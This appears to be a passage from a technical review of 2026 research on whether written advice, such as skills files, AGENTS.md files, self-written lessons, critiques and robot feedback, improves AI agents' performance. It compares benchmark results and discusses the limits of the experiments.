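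Agents write much better skills when they can keep improving them. In *Skill∞* (2026), agents using GPT-6 Luna attempted 83 SkillsBench tasks. They passed 45.5% with no skill, 42.9% with one they had simply written for themselves, 56.4% with curated skills, and 60.7% with skills that a program had repeatedly optimised. Each optimised skill was specific to one task, whereas the curated skills had to cover a class of problems, so the optimised ones might be less useful elsewhere. Curated skills were still ahead in science, finance and cybersecurity. *SkillAlchemy* (2026) found a smaller lead, 1.5 points, for automatically created skills. In its media tasks, those skills described the overall procedure well but more often left out steps and settings at the points where agents tend to fail.

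In SkillsBench, each task came with its own skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that skills helped less when agents had to find the right one in a large collection. Agents often failed to recognise which skills were worth opening, and the skills they found often lacked the details they needed.

### Instructions that agents follow without benefit

Developers often put general advice about a project in a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read before they start. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted the tasks with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file.

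The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and the generated ones lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was the only significant result among four comparisons, and each agent attempted each task only once. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no clear effect on correctness in 288 runs, but its sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to 10 points for one agent and 15 for the other.

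Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents generally followed the instructions in the files, which led them to explore and test more, and that the generated files raised the cost of a task by more than 20%. The advice didn't make the agents more successful, likely in part because an agent can learn much of what these files contain by looking through the project. An agent couldn't have worked out a government agency's preferred statistical method that way.

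### Lessons compared with raw trajectories

Agents can also write advice for themselves while they are still learning. In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on household tasks, online shopping and two puzzle games. After each episode, the model reviews its trajectory (the full record of what it saw and did), estimates how much of the task it completed, and writes a short lesson for its memory. In later episodes, it receives lessons from similar tasks in only half of its attempts at a task, so that it keeps exploring independently.

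The system chooses lessons by the score

S = α · similarity + (1 − α) · [ u + √(ln N / n) ]

Similarity compares the current task with the one that produced the lesson. The usefulness u starts at 0.5 and rises or falls with the results of episodes that used the lesson. N is the number of times the agent has retrieved any lesson, n is the number of times it has retrieved this one, and α sets the balance between similarity and the other terms. Suppose α is 0.5 and N is 100. A lesson with a similarity of 0.8 and a usefulness of 0.6 scores about 0.91 if the agent has retrieved it 25 times, while a lesson with lower values of 0.7 and 0.5 scores about 1.14 if the agent has retrieved it only four times. The rule therefore leads the agent to try neglected advice, much as a reinforcement learner tries neglected actions. Repeated failures lower a lesson's ranking but never change its wording.

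In WebShop, a simulated online shop, RetroAgent succeeded in 78.9% of tasks, or 82.3% when training also rewarded it for judging its own success correctly. EvolveR, a system that reuses raw trajectories as examples, reached 17.6%. The researchers conclude that lessons are more useful than trajectories, because trajectories are full of details that matter only to one task.

The gap is too large for that explanation alone. Zhang and colleagues took EvolveR's score from earlier work, and ordinary reinforcement learning without memory reached 66.9% in their own tests. Either the raw trajectories were extremely harmful or EvolveR's training differed in other important ways. RetroAgent also had an extra reward for partial progress and different rules for choosing memories and adding up each episode's reward. The researchers tested several of these differences separately.

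| Training method | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 66.9% |
| With the new way of adding up reward | 74.7% |
| The same, plus lessons chosen by similarity alone | 70.1% |
| The same, plus lessons chosen by the full rule | 78.6% |
| The same, plus the progress reward but no lessons | 79.7% |

Well-chosen lessons raised a comparable learner's score by about 4 points, while lessons chosen by similarity alone seem to have lowered it. The progress reward, which contains no words, helped about as much as the best lessons. None of these comparisons replaces the lessons with the trajectories they came from, although the memory stores both, so none directly tests whether a general statement transfers better than a record of behaviour.

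RetroAgent kept training while it used its lessons, so they also affected its weights. Removing the memory at the end lowered success only from 82.3% to 77.1%, so most of the agent's skill no longer depended on reading the lessons.

### Training the first attempt to match the second

Song and colleagues designed a method to train the benefit of written feedback into a model's weights, so that the model does better on its first attempt without feedback. The idea is the same as in the advice distillation that Watkins and colleagues used for maze-running agents.

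1. The model receives a problem x₀ and writes a first answer, y₀.
2. Another model writes a critique of up to 200 words, which may locate the mistake and suggest how to fix it.
3. The model receives the problem again with its first answer and the critique, a longer prompt called x₁, and writes a second answer, y₁.
4. Training makes a successful y₁ more likely as a response to x₀ alone.

Because these critiques can suggest a fix, they count as advice here. The aim is to maximise the expected reward of a first answer:

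J(π) = E[ R(x₀, y) ], with y drawn from π(· | x₀)

For each second answer, the method changes the weights in the direction

A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀), where A = R(x₀, y₁) − b

The gradient ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) is the change that would make the second answer more likely when the model doesn't see the critique. A sets the size of that change, and a negative A makes the answer less likely. The baseline b is the average reward of the model's *first* answers to the problem.

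The average reward of the second answers would be a more usual baseline, but good advice could then stop the model from learning. Suppose two of the model's eight first answers are right, and all eight second answers are right after the critiques. With the second-answer average of 1 as the baseline, every A is 0, so the model learns nothing from the second answers. With the first-answer average of 0.25, every A is 0.75. A shrinks as the first answers improve and reaches 0 when they are all correct.

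Strictly, the method should also weight each second answer by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. This weight is the product of the same ratio for each token (a word or part of a word). If each of 100 tokens is 10% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. These weights vary so much that they make training unstable, so Song and colleagues left them out. Omitting them biases the estimate slightly but worked better in their tests.

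They also tried training the model to predict the critiques, much as Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to predict explanations. The table shows results for first answers with no feedback. Scores range from 0 to 100% on puzzles and mathematics and from 1 to 10 on writing.

| Task | Before training | Reward, one attempt | Reward, two attempts with critique | Matching the second attempt | Predicting critiques |
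|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

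The fourth column shows ordinary reinforcement learning across both attempts. In most tasks, it improved first answers no more than training on single attempts did. The model learned to use critiques, but this didn't help it answer without them. Binary Matrix was a clear exception, with a rise from 12.5% to 95.0%.

As a control, the researchers replaced each critique with a statement only of whether the answer was correct. Matching the second attempt then worked less well on the logic puzzles and mathematics, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, which has about 29 times as many parameters as the learner, and some revealed much of the solution. In one Shortest Path puzzle, the learner wrongly answered that no route existed, and the critique listed every square on the way to the goal, which amounts to a demonstration in words. None of the comparison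 models trained on the larger model's own solutions, so the study doesn't show that critiques teach more than demonstrations.

The study tested each kind of puzzle on new examples of the same kind, so it contains little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. WritingBench comes closest to a test of transfer, because the models had trained only on stories and the benchmark includes other kinds of writing. Training to match the second attempt scored 6.71 on WritingBench, compared with 5.92 for training on single attempts and 6.29 for ordinary training on both attempts. This lead is much smaller than the one in the puzzles.

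### Feedback that a robot first had to learn to use

Robots that follow written instructions may have inherited much less grounding than a chatbot. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked with a robot policy trained on demonstrations with instructions such as "turn on the stove". It succeeded in 96% of simulated tasks in normal conditions, but a version of the policy succeeded only 51% of the time when requests were reworded, for example as "the stove needs to be on now".

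The main experiments added a fault called a drift, which shifts every movement by a fixed amount. The drift was either the same in every episode or chosen at random for each one. Claude Opus 5.5, a model that handles images and text, estimated the drift by comparing the robot's commands with its actual movements. The system turned this estimate into feedback such as "push right, slightly".

| Robot policy | Same drift every time | Random drift | No drift |
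|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 9% | 42% | 96% |
| Feedback added to the instruction, no training | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Trained to use feedback | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Program that subtracts the estimated drift | 84% | 93% | 93% |

Adding good advice to the instruction made the untrained policy perform worse. The extra text disturbed the robot's movements, but the meaning had no effect, since the robot moved the same way when the advice recommended the opposite direction.

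To teach the policy what the feedback meant, the researchers adjusted its planned movements to cancel the estimated drift and trained it to produce the adjusted movements. If the policy plans to move 0.3 to the right and the model estimates a drift of 0.1 to the left, the target is 0.4 to the right, paired with feedback to push right. In about half the training examples, the researchers replaced the feedback with advice about a different drift and changed the target to match. The same scene could then come with "push left" and a target of 0.2 to the right, so the policy couldn't find the right movement without reading the advice. In a smaller version of the experiment, these altered examples raised success from 47% to 82% with the fixed drift and from 56% to 80% with the random one. Earlier studies had used mismatched advice only as a control, not for training.

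The trained policy could also use feedback in tasks left out of the feedback training. In 14 such tasks for a two-armed robot, success rose from 8% to 69% with the fixed drift and from 29% to 44% with the random one. Without drift, the original policy already had a 91% success rate across the robot's full set of 50 tasks, so the test mainly measured how well the policy used feedback, not whether it could learn new tasks. As in Watkins and colleagues' mazes, the policy received new advice each time.

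The program in the last row subtracted the estimated drift directly and did about as well without using words, although someone had to know the robot's controls to write it. When there was no drift, the adviser sometimes reported one anyway, and the feedback lowered success from 96% to 89%.

### Learning unfamiliar games without advice

How much advice helps depends on how well the agent would have done without it, and that baseline has changed very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games and the best models scored below 1%.

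By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard software, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The best current models can therefore learn most of these unfamiliar games without being told how to play.

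Many of the older experiments measured the benefit of advice against very weak baselines. Without help, Toro Icarte and colleagues' agent never reached the last door on the harder maps, and Bhatta and colleagues' PPO agent never succeeded in the larger grid. These results show that advice can rescue a learner that starts with no knowledge of keys, doors or goals, but they are a poor guide to how much the same advice would help a model that can work out an unfamiliar game by itself. Comparisons between equally capable agents, such as the crafting and odd-one-out experiments, are less affected by this problem, though their agents also started with far less knowledge than a current language model.

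A language model that plays without advice has still had a lot of help from language. Its training text includes many descriptions of games and how people solve them, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that experience alone is enough. The test also has no version with advice, and advice can't raise the score of a model that already scores 100%.

Stronger learners do not always gain less from advice. In SkillsBench, the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points from skills, perhaps because it could not use them well. GPT-5.5 had the highest score without skills and still gained 15.8 points in the same harness. Many SkillsBench tasks depend on conventions that an agent would be unlikely to discover by trial and error, whereas it can discover the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game by playing it.
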